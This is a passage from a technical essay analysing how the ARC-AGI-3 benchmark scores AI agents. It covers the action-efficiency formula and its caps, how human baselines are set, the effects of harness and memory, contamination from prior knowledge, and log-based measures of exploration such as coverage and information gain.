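If people need 10 actions and the agent takes 20, the ratio is 0.5 and the level scores 25%. If the agent takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the level scores 1%. The Foundation uses the second case as its example, but it can't occur on the official leaderboard. The run would end there at 50 actions, so a finished level scores at least 4%.

The official sources are inconsistent about the cap. The formula in the Foundation's paper limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, so a level could score up to 132%. But the same paper and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115% as the highest level score. *VISTA* (2026), which describes an agent scored with the official software, applies the cap after squaring, as the formula above does. Under that rule, an agent reaches the cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

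The next step averages a game's level scores, weighting each by its level number. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, so the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. The Foundation gives early levels little weight because an agent may win them by chance. The public games have six to ten levels, so the first level's share is even smaller, from 1/21 down to 1/55.

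A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finishes four of five levels can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however fast it is. The benchmark score is the plain average over all games.

The two caps together have an odd consequence. Suppose an agent takes four times the human number of actions on the first of five levels, which earns 6.25%, and then reaches the 115% cap on the other four. Its weighted average is

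(1 × 0.0625 + 14 × 1.15) / 15 ≈ 108%,

which the second cap reduces to 100%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with very wasteful exploration on the first level, where the agent knows least. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that 100% means the AI matched or beat median human efficiency on every level, but the 115% cap, which the same announcement introduced, makes that untrue.

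Penalizing probing only lightly on the first level may be sensible, since that is the best time to do it. But the limit of five times the baseline can penalize it heavily. Without the limit, an agent that needs six times the human number of actions on the first level and then matches people on the other four would score 93.5%. With the limit, its run ends on the first level and it scores zero. The Foundation calls the limit's effect negligible because a very slow win earns almost nothing anyway, but ending the run also prevents the agent from scoring on later levels.

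### How many options there are to try

The button machine from earlier shows when counting actions works. One of its buttons wins, and a scanner can test any group of them. If we treat it as a game with one level, the score can't exceed 100%. With eight buttons, a player can find the winner in three scans and then press it, so we can use four actions as the human baseline.

An agent that ignores the scanner and presses untried buttons one after another is equally likely to win on any press from the first to the eighth. It scores 100% if it wins within four presses, and 64%, 44%, 33% or 25% if it wins on the fifth, sixth, seventh or eighth, for an average of about 71%. Half of its runs score 100%, so a perfect score on this machine is weak evidence that an agent used the scanner.

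Adding buttons changes this quickly because each extra scan covers twice as many buttons. The table shows the blind agent's average score with unlimited presses.

| Buttons | Human baseline | Blind agent's score | The same without squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 71% | 82% |
| 64 | 7 | 20% | 34% |
| 1,024 | 11 | 2% | 6% |

So efficiency scoring separates search from exploration only when there are far more options than the number of probes an explorer needs. Squaring helps, but going from eight buttons to 64 helps far more. The very short first level of vc33 is probably closer to the small machine. A level that takes people hundreds of actions may be closer to the large one, but not necessarily, because a long corridor also takes many actions and has no options to choose between.

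### What happened in the preview

The 2025 preview competition provides some real figures. At the time, ARC Prize had only preliminary human data and used an earlier scoring rule, based on the unsquared ratio of human to agent actions.

| Entry | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | learned which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
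| Fluxonian | language model writing programs | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Blind Squirrel | rules and a map of screens | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Play Zero Agent | random play and a language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | language model | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | graph search | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | random play with rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |

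The graph search completed 12 levels in 278,158 actions and earned 3.64%. Fluxonian completed only five levels but used far fewer actions, 11,890, and earned 8.04%. Even Tomas Engine, which often crashed and finished a single level, scored slightly higher than the graph search. In these cases, counting actions did what the designers wanted, because it removed most of the credit for levels won by trying everything.

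The scoring rule didn't reliably reward efficiency. StochasticGoose won the competition with nearly as many actions as the graph search, although it mostly learned where to click. The totals in the table can't explain this, because they include actions on levels that the agent never finished. Those levels score zero whether the agent gives up after ten actions or a hundred thousand. An agent can therefore finish three levels quickly and then spend days stuck on the fourth without lowering its score. Judging efficiency requires the number of actions on each completed level.

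### What the action count leaves out

RHAE counts the actions an agent spends exploring and the actions it spends executing as one total. Suppose someone who knows a level can win it in 20 actions, and the human baseline is 40. One agent finds the rule with five well-chosen probes, then takes 35 actions to win. Another needs 20 probes to find the rule, then wins in 20 actions. Both take 40 actions and score 100%, although the first explored much better.

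The count also excludes everything that happens outside the game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tests coding agents that can write a simulation of the game from what they have seen. The agent can then try any number of plans in the simulation without using an action, whereas restarting a level in the real game counts as one. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent that had to build a simulation and check it against its records completed every public level with fewer than half the actions of the human baseline. A version that only had to keep written notes, but could still run code, also completed every level, with 41% fewer actions than the baseline. The model came out after the public games did, so Rodionov treats these results as evidence about the public set only.

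There is a reasonable case for leaving thinking out of the score, because an agent that works hard on each result needs fewer probes, and a test of exploration should arguably reward that. But once the agent knows the rules, it can also use simulation to plan a shorter route to the goal. If two agents choose equally good probes, the one with more computing time for planning will score higher.

Because the score is capped, a level where an agent used 10% fewer actions than the human counts the same as one where it used 90% fewer. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports on another agent that writes search routines in Python. In one run, it completed 143 of the 183 public levels and earned the maximum score on 62% of those. *VISTA* reports total actions alongside RHAE to show the differences that the cap hides.

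Scoring the same runs under different rules shows most clearly how much the choice of rule matters. Ning and colleagues published four scores for the same runs of their path-drawing puzzles. The table shows three of the 18 models they tested.

| Scoring | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHAE, first five levels | 36.4 | 30.6 | 29.8 |
| The same without caps | 156.3 | 210.9 | 224.1 |
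| Against the shortest solution, first five levels | 20.9 | 21.2 | 19.5 |
| RHAE, all 20 levels | 8.3 | 9.4 | 12.8 |

Fable 5 has the highest main score of the three models but the lowest on two of the other scores. The scores against the shortest solution are too close to rank the models, but the other differences are large. Some cap seems necessary, because without any, an agent that solves a 20-action level in four actions gets 2,500% on it, and a few lucky or brilliant levels can decide the ranking. But part of Fable 5's lead comes from the caps and from counting only the first five levels, so the first row alone doesn't show that it is the best explorer of the three.

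### Who sets the human baseline

The Foundation recruited 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games in a San Francisco testing centre. They had 90 minutes and no instructions about the games, and each person could attempt each game only once. Staff suggested moving on after 20 minutes on one game and ended the attempt after 30. Participants earned $115 to $140 for the session, plus $5 for every game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of those people completed every level.

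People earned the $5 for finishing, regardless of how many actions they took. Because they were timed, a person who pressed keys quickly to see what happened may have done better than one who considered every move. The official prompt doesn't tell models that actions affect the score either, but the people who build agents know the scoring rule and can design for it. An agent could therefore beat the baseline by thinking between moves, without being better at choosing what to test. More generally, *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts RHAE as useful evidence about behaviour but argues that human-like efficiency doesn't define good reasoning.

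The baseline for each level is now the upper median among the people who completed it, so the third-fastest person sets it whether four or five people finish. At launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best player out of ten, and no level could score more than 100%. The ARC Prize Foundation left out the top player to avoid outliers, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The Foundation changed both rules on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

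The Foundation gave two reasons for the changes. First, on at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong guess put the lowest action count out of reach. Because the second-best player set the baseline, that one guess could largely determine the score. Second, a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on nearly every level and still score below 100% because of one poor level. For example, an agent that is very fast on the first four of five levels but takes twice the human number of actions on the last would have scored 75% under the old cap and scores 85% under the new one. The Foundation reports that the changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

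On the hardest levels, the new baseline is often the same as the old one, because when only two or three people finish a level, the upper median is the second-best player. This happens on the last level of five public games, and last levels carry the most weight. Only two of 12 people finished sp80, so the slower of them is the baseline for 29% of that game's score.

People who fail a level don't affect its baseline. The Foundation's published results for the public games list 342 plays, of which 145 (42%) completed the game. So "humans can solve 100% of the games" means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person would score 100%. For five of the games, the Foundation lists the levels completed in all ten plays. Even if every completed level earned full marks, those players would average at most 67%. *momom2's shortform*, a critical comment on the forum LessWrong,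 roughly estimates from the Foundation's graphs that the average person would score 40% to 80%.

A bigger problem for measuring exploration is that the baseline records how many actions people took, not whether they explored. If everyone who tried the 64-button machine had overlooked the scanner and pressed buttons blindly, the baseline would be about 33 presses instead of seven, and a blind agent would average about 76% instead of 20%. RHAE would correctly show that the agent was about as efficient as people, but it would not measure exploration, because neither the agent nor the people had explored.

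### Using optimal play to estimate the cost of exploring

The Foundation has a second reference point that might help. It estimates the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands a game. It then compares this with the best first-run play, which combines the lowest action count any tester achieved on each level. The Foundation says the difference captures the actions needed to explore and learn the mechanics.

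On the eight-button machine, someone who knows the winning button needs one action. If all ten testers use three scans and a press, the difference is three, which is the number of scans. But if they all press blindly, there is a 74% chance that at least one hits the winner on the first press. The difference is then zero, which would suggest there was nothing to find out.

Taking the best of ten people favours lucky guesses, which shrink the difference, especially when the best is chosen separately for each level. Clumsy play increases the difference, because a tester who knows the rules may still take a detour. An exploratory action that also brings the player closer to the goal adds nothing to it. The difference is therefore a rough guide to which levels have something to discover. A more direct estimate would come from having the same people replay a level with new details but the same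 rules, and counting how many actions they save.

### What squaring does

Without squaring, an agent that takes twice as many actions as people do would score 50%. The Foundation considers that too generous, so it squares the ratio to separate near-human play from clearly worse play. It cites a robotics measure, Success weighted by Path Length, as its inspiration, though that measure uses the ratio of the shortest path to the path taken without squaring it.

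momom2 objects that the rule punishes performance below the human level quadratically "for no reason" and so is most informative close to that level. The Foundation did give a reason, but the second half of the complaint is right. An agent that improves from ten times the human number of actions to five times gains three points. One that improves from a ratio of 0.9 to 1.0 gains 19. When all the agents are weak, the score barely registers large differences between them, and the number of levels completed is more useful.

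Squaring also favours gambling, which matters more for exploration. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions per level. A careful agent always spends 10 actions on probes and 10 on the solution, so it scores 25%. A gambler skips the probes and acts on its first guess. Half the time it is right and finishes in 10 actions, scoring 100%. The other half it needs 100 actions and scores 1%. The gambler averages 55 actions per level, nearly three times as many as the careful agent, yet its average score is 50.5%, about twice as high. Under the unsquared rule, the gambler would average 55% and the careful agent 50%.

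The official limit on actions makes gambling riskier, because a failed gamble ends the run before the agent can play any later levels. The limit doesn't deter gambling on the last level, which has the highest weight and no levels after it.

### Does RHAE penalise poor information gain?

*Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026), which claims that all 25 public games can be won without exploring, also argues that the squared ratio has a deeper connection to exploration. It describes every strategy by its speed and depth. Speed is the expected value of one divided by the number of actions, and depth is the average information gained per exploratory action. A strategy is on the Pareto frontier if no other strategy does better on one of these without doing worse on the other.

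Liew claims that RHAE is highest for strategies on this frontier, and that the loss from leaving it is "second-order". A second-order loss grows with the square of the deviation, so it is tiny for small deviations and quadruples when the deviation doubles. If this were true, RHAE could be read as a penalty for learning too little from each probe.

The proposition assumes that the frontier is convex and that the agent isn't at the cap. Liew says that convexity is unproved in general, but the appendix proves it for a toy game with two equally likely rules. In that game, one exploratory action reveals the rule, a plan based on the right rule takes k more actions, and a plan based on the wrong one wastes M actions. The proof extends to games that meet two conditions: every probe yields the same expected information whatever the agent already knows, and the chance of having the right rule rises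 linearly with the information gathered. Few interesting games meet both conditions. Even in the submarine game, the expected information from a probe changes after every miss.

The appendix also contradicts the proposition. Its expansion gives a loss proportional to the shortfall in depth, not to its square. With Liew's example values, k = 5 and M = 100, an agent that always explores takes 6 actions and one that never does averages 52.5. If we use 6 as the baseline and put the average number of actions into the formula, as Liew does, skipping exploration in one run out of 1,000 lowers the score by 1.5 points. Skipping it in two lowers the score by 3.0 points, whereas a quadratic loss would be about 6. Liew notes that the loss is linear here and attributes the quadratic structure to the form of RHAE, which only restates that the Foundation chose to square the ratio.

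The toy game has no trade-off either, because exploring more often raises both speed and depth. The agent that always explores is best on both, so the frontier is a single point. The calculation also squares an average number of actions, whereas the benchmark scores each run and then averages the scores. If a wrong plan counts as a failure, a guesser in the toy game gets full marks half the time and zero otherwise. Skipping exploration in one run out of 1,000 then lowers the average score by 0.05 points, about a thirtieth of the drop Liew's expansion gives.

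The proposal is partly right, because uninformative probes use up actions, which lowers the score. But RHAE contains no term for information, so an agent that learned a lot can get the same score as one that needed to learn little or guessed well. On the eight-button machine, a first press reveals about half as much as a first scan, yet an agent that only presses gets full marks half the time.

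## Separating exploration from memory, harness and prior knowledge

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November. Models improved a great deal over that time, but the score reflects more than exploration. In September, OpenAI's newly released GPT-6 Astra scored 45 points higher on the same hidden games, at the same reasoning effort, when the testers switched harnesses.

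### Scores since the launch

At launch, every frontier model scored below 1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 then set a record of about 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and two weeks later ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for Anthropic's new model.

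All these scores are for the semi-private set with the plain official harness, now called the Standard harness. In September, ARC Prize published results for a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves a model's reasoning between requests. The table gives the semi-private scores for both.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
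| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the Foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. Its score for Fable 5.2 is 97.72%, presumably with the adapter, because the model's Standard score is far lower. It also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%.

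Even the scores in the Standard column aren't entirely comparable. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it changed the official prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, because GPT and Gemini models had behaved differently from the others under the original wording.

The prize competition has its own hidden games, and entries must run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

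### What each harness keeps

A game can last hundreds of turns, and on each turn a language model can use only what the harness sends back to it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that in July the official harness showed GPT-5.6 Sol its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but discarded its private reasoning after every action. If the model worked out a rule but didn't put it in a note, it had to work out the rule again on the next turn.

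The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most the last 42 screens. On a level that takes 100 actions, it would have lost more than half of its observations by the end. Later levels build on earlier ones, but the model could keep what it had learned from them only by repeating it in its notes.

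OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The other, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public set, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI doesn't report a score for each setting alone, so we don't know which mattered more.

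Competition entrants store what an agent learns in other ways. The system in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, writes confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts to files. It scored 75.56% on the contest's running leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours.

| Harness | What the model can still use later | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
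| Standard | recent screens and moves, notes it chose to keep | private reasoning, oldest messages |
| Provider Adapter | private reasoning, a summary of older messages | details missing from the summary |
| Frieder's system | files of rules, failed ideas and scripts | anything the agent didn't write down |

### Poor exploration or lost results?

Suppose two agents play the eight-button machine with four actions each. The first makes the three scans that together always identify the winner, but its harness shows it only the latest result. One scan leaves four possible buttons, so it wins a quarter of the time. The second agent remembers everything but wastes its scans by testing button 1 three times, and it also wins a quarter of the time. If a tester gives both agents full memory, the first always wins and the second doesn't improve.

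GPT-6 Astra looks much more like the first agent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports the model's scores at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

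The two figures that people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. Going from medium to maximum effort adds 24 points with the Standard harness but almost nothing with the adapter. We would expect this if much of the extra reasoning goes into rediscovering what the model had already found, although the adapter scores were so close to 100% that they had little room to rise.

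TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so the way the adapter handles old messages may account for much of its advantage. That is my guess, and confirming it would require testing each setting.

Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level with both harnesses. On those combinations, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

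So Astra could find out what it needed to know in nearly all the hidden games, and its 62.7% score is a poor guide to how well the model explores. But the score fairly describes the model and the Standard harness together, because exploration includes using what one has learned, and a system that loses the results of its probes can't do that, however good the probes are.

Memory also affects the probes, because an agent that has forgotten a test may repeat it. A variant of the replay control could separate forgetting from poor probing. The tester shows a fresh copy of the model the full record of a run with the Standard harness and asks it to finish the level. If the copy succeeds quickly, the original run had gathered enough evidence and then lost it. If the copy has to start probing again, the original probes were poor.

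A better harness doesn't help equally in every game. The Foundation's launch paper describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness from Duke University, in which the model plays by writing and running Python code. On a variant of the public game TR87, the model scored 0.0% with the plain harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On another public game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with both. An average of the two games would hide this difference. The TR87 result means that the model was capable of finding and using the game's rules, so its zero with the plain harness wasn't evidence that it couldn't explore. The BP35 result could be due to bad exploration, bad planning or some other weakness that Duke's harness didn't fix.

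Memory and code tools don't guarantee a high score either. A general-purpose harness with both scored only 5.2% on the public set in May, according to ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*.

### A common harness or the one people use

ARC Prize argues for a plain harness because it makes a model's shortcomings more visible and comparisons fairer. A plain harness also matters for measuring exploration, because a harness can contain exploration strategies that people wrote. ARC Prize's announcement of the competition's first milestone winners describes one in Reki's second-placed entry. The entry's fallback and exploratory clicks favour small, button-like shapes in rare colours, and it stops clicking on a type of object that never responds. These are sensible ways to probe an unfamiliar game, but the model didn't come up with them.

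OpenAI argues that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that its products keep it available. A test of how an agent will cope with unfamiliar software should give it the memory it will have there. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but the argument doesn't depend on that. François Chollet, who devised ARC-AGI, largely accepts the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general API settings acceptable if they weren't developed for the benchmark and are available to all users. He acknowledges "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thinks it tolerable if they report the settings and the cost.

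A common harness isn't neutral either, because it disadvantages a model that keeps its conclusions in private reasoning more than one that writes them in its notes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the ARC Prize team credits Opus 5's lead in July to stronger logical reasoning. That may well be right, but fuller notes would also have helped it. The choice of harness also changes which model comes first. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points with the Standard harness but trails it by about two in ARC Prize's results table.

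For a claim about exploration, the plain harness is most useful as a lower bound. Losing its reasoning makes the task harder for the model, so a model that does badly may only have forgotten what it had worked out earlier.

### Why public-set scores don't count

The Foundation's replay program scores 100% on the public set by sending recorded human moves to the games. It doesn't run any tests or learn any rules, so even a perfect score on this set doesn't rule out that an agent already had the answers.

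Few developers would submit a program like that as an AI agent, but an agent can be given the answers in subtler ways. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reports that a small Gemini Flash model scored 37.33 when it started without notes. When it received what GPT-5.6 had learned, it scored 96.42 and wrote only a third as much. The software company presents this as a way to make cheap models more useful, and it may be. As a test of exploration, though, it is close to a control in which the agent is told the rules. The small model could play nearly all the games once it had the knowledge, but the extra 59 points came from another model's discoveries.

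Other public-set scores are harder to interpret. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens and plans with it. The 99% can't establish that this is real exploration, though it sounds like it. The researchers also used a second model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score, so the result is partly a best of two attempts.

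The public games are also easier. With the official harness, Sol scores 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private set. This makes some published comparisons misleading. The Decoder's report compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score is from the public set and Opus 5's is from the hidden one. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* also compares Opus 5's score in the Strands harness with the official 30.16%. Outside developers can run only the public games themselves, so those two scores almost certainly come from different sets as well as different harnesses.

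Developers can't rely on the public games even for their own decisions. The third-placed entrant for the first milestone prize found that results on those games didn't reliably predict results on the hidden leaderboard.

### Knowing the game already

Hidden games prevent an agent from replaying a solution, but the agent may still recognise how a game works. Every player brings some knowledge to a new game, so the Foundation builds its games only on "core knowledge priors", basic ideas it expects any player to have. A problem arises when an agent knows much more about this kind of game than the people who set the baseline.

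The button machine shows how much that can matter. Suppose an agent has played thousands of similar machines and learned that the red button wins 90% of the time, with the other seven sharing the remaining 10% equally. Its uncertainty at the start is 0.75 bits, compared with 3 bits for a newcomer. With four actions, a fixed list that begins with the red button wins

0.9 + 0.1 × 3/7 ≈ 94%

of the time. An agent that uses the scanner still always wins, so for this agent feedback is worth about 0.06, compared with 0.5 for the newcomer. The machine is the same, but it hardly requires exploration any more.

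A developer can create this situation by building games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and training a model on them. This could teach the model to test one unfamiliar object at a time, an exploration skill that would be useful in many other settings. It could also teach the model that a shrinking bar usually counts the remaining moves, or that a shape in the corner usually shows the target pattern. If the hidden games follow the same conventions, the model can use that knowledge instead of exploring. Both kinds of learning raise the score on hidden games.

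Ruling out training on the test games therefore isn't enough. Frieder's system meets that condition and has no learned exploration policy, but one of the selected submissions switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning. Interpreting its score requires knowing how closely the training games resembled the hidden ones. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) raised the general problem in *ARC Prize 2025*, before ARC-AGI-3 came out. They linked the performance of reasoning models to how much knowledge their training covers, and warned that this creates new forms of contamination.

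### Fewer actions than people

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. If this figure covers all levels, it must come from the adapter runs, because beating the median that often would give a score of roughly 90% or more.

Astra may have chosen better probes than people did, or it may have recognised the mechanics and needed fewer. It may also have planned shorter routes once it had identified the rules. Human performance is not a demanding standard here either, as OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

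ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game's state and plan its moves. This is good evidence that the model represents how a game works, but the rules could have come either from a few well-chosen tests or from a first screen that looked familiar.

Comparing an agent with optimal play can help show whether it explored, because some scores are too efficient to include much exploration. On the machine with 1,024 buttons, a player who knows the winning button needs one action, and a player who doesn't needs 11 to be sure of winning. Without prior knowledge, even the best possible explorer wins within three actions only 0.4% of the time, so an agent that regularly does so must already know something about the machine. For ARC-AGI-3, testers can estimate how many actions an informed player needs, but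 not how many a newcomer needs, because nobody has listed the rules a newcomer should consider possible. Still, if an agent completes a level with an unfamiliar mechanic in almost the same number of actions as an informed player, it can have used very few of them for tests.

Changing the games would provide stronger evidence. A tester can keep a game's rules and replace its colours and shapes, or keep the first screen and change what the keys and objects do. The two explanations then predict different results.

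| Version of the game | Agent that explores efficiently | Agent that recognises the mechanic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | few actions | few actions |
| New appearance, same rules | about as many as before | more than before |
| Same first screen, new rules | slightly more than before | many more, starting with moves that fit the old rules |

People also have expectations, such as that the up key moves something up, so they need to play the altered versions too. Otherwise a tester might mistake ordinary adjustment to the change for a sign of memorisation. The test is whether the change lowers the agent's performance more than it lowers that of people who have never seen either version.

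A misleading first frame is a particularly useful version of the last row. The opening screen resembles a well-known type of puzzle, but the game works differently, and an early action can reveal this. Even a good explorer may begin with the obvious guess, so the test should measure how many actions it takes to abandon that guess after the first result that contradicts it.

A check that takes less work is to ask the model to describe the rules and the goal before its first action, then compare its answer with the game's code. If the model is right about most levels, it had little left to explore. The tester should ask in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't influence how the model plays.

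### What to report

A developer or tester who wants to present an ARC-AGI-3 score as evidence of exploration should do at least the following:

1. Give the set, the harness, the prompt version, the reasoning effort, the cost and the number of runs next to every score, and say whether it is an average or the best attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Adding "with the Provider Adapter" would have prevented much of the confusion. TNW admits that its own coverage set this figure against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.
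2. Run the same model in several harnesses: the common plain one, the one its users get, and one that lets it write notes and code. Anything in a harness that suggests which actions to try needs a separate run with that part removed.
3. Switch each kind of memory on and off separately. For OpenAI's two settings this means four runs, with neither, each alone and both, on the same games and with the same limit on actions.
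4. Use hidden games for the main score, and include altered versions and misleading first frames. Disclose any training on games in the same format, with enough examples for others to judge how similar they are.
5. Publish the complete log of at least some games, including every observation, every action and everything the harness sent back to the model. ARC Prize studied 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 went wrong. The reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves is opaque to testers, so for the highest scores the record of actions is the main evidence of how the model found things out.

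## Measuring exploration from the record of actions

An agent's success rate can rise while its exploration gets worse. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding it for completing tasks in three text-based worlds. Its average success rate rose from 23.4% to 73.9%. They also put the model in these worlds without a task and asked it to find out as much as it could. Before training, it discovered 28.5% of what there was to find, but afterwards it discovered only 18.8%.

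A complete log of a run lets us measure exploration more directly. We can calculate how much of the world the agent saw and how informative its probes were, or check whether a discovery changed what it did next. But an agent can do well on any of these measures without exploring, so a tester needs to know how that could happen before relying on one.

### How much the agent saw

Ye and colleagues use the game's own code to list checkpoints for each world: places the agent can reach, objects, and actions that work on them. If there are M checkpoints and the agent reaches m of them, then

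coverage = m / M.

A program searches the log for text showing that the agent reached a checkpoint. For example, a room counts when its description appears, and an action counts when it succeeds.

With up to 100 steps per world, Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% of the checkpoints on average, GPT-4.1 covered 49.3%, and three small open models covered between 22% and 31%. The number of steps did not predict coverage well. In a simulated science lab, Llama 3.1 8B took 97.5 steps and covered 33.7% of the checkpoints, while Opus took 97.8 steps and covered 89.3%.

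The researchers then gave each explorer's notes to the same Qwen3-4B model and had it attempt tasks. Its success rate rose by 8.6 points with Opus's notes and by 2.0 points with GPT-4.1's, but fell slightly with notes from the small models. This suggests that coverage reflects something useful, although stronger models probably also write better notes.

A script could get high coverage by walking into every room and trying every action on every object, without forming any idea of how the world works. Ye and colleagues compare only language models, so we don't know how such a script's coverage would compare with Opus's 89.5%. A model with low coverage, meanwhile, may still be able to explore. In one example, the model trained only on tasks typed "done" after seeing the first room, perhaps because it had no task to give it a reason to continue.

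Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, measure whether an agent looks in useful places. They take all the distinct states an agent visits over many runs, U, and the subset that lies on at least one successful run, U⁺. Their measure is

ρ = |U⁺| / |U|.

Computing ρ, the share of visited states that lie on successful paths, requires a log of states and a record of which runs succeeded, but no list of checkpoints. One experiment compared agents trained only on rewards with agents that had first learned to describe the current state and predict the next one. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the second group visited fewer states (25 instead of 40) but had a higher ρ (0.480 instead of 0.125). About 12 of its states were therefore on successful paths, compared with 5 for the first group.

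However, ρ depends heavily on winning. An agent that wins every run gets ρ = 1 by definition, even if it replays a memorised solution. An agent that deliberately touches an unknown object, loses and learns from the loss gets a lower ρ. ρ is therefore most informative when comparing agents with similar success rates.

### How informative the probes were

Coverage counts opening an empty drawer the same as discovering how the only exit works. If the evaluator can list the possible rules, information gain (the reduction in uncertainty about which rule is true) is a better measure of what a probe contributes. In the Twenty Questions games of Dutta and colleagues, a program removes every candidate that conflicts with an answer. If the candidates in the remaining set C are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂|C| bits. The evaluator can calculate this from the game log alone, even if the model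 never states what it believes.

To compare a whole run with the best possible one, the researchers calculate the smallest expected number of questions from any set C:

V(C) = min over questions of [1 + Σ (|Cᵢ| / |C|) V(Cᵢ)].

A question's possible answers divide C into the groups Cᵢ, and V is zero once only one candidate remains. The "planning gap" is the average number of questions the model uses minus the number the best strategy uses. On the eight-button machine, pressing one button after another identifies the winner after 4.4 actions on average, while scanning takes 3. The gap is about 1.4 actions, and with 64 buttons it grows to about 26.

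Dutta and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tables of 25 to 300 items. Uncertainty fell steadily as the models asked questions, but they still needed more questions than the best strategy. These models are more than a year old, so newer ones may come closer to the best strategy.

The same method works for a game if the evaluator can build variants of it. Suppose four keys each move a piece in a different direction, and a new player has no idea which key does what. There are 24 possible assignments, or 4.58 bits of uncertainty. If nothing blocks the piece, pressing one key leaves 6 assignments (a gain of 2 bits), pressing a second leaves 2 (1.58 bits), and pressing a third leaves 1 (1 bit), while pressing the first key again gains nothing. To calculate these gains from a log, the evaluator runs the agent's actions in all 24 variants and discards each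 variant when its screen first differs from what the agent saw.

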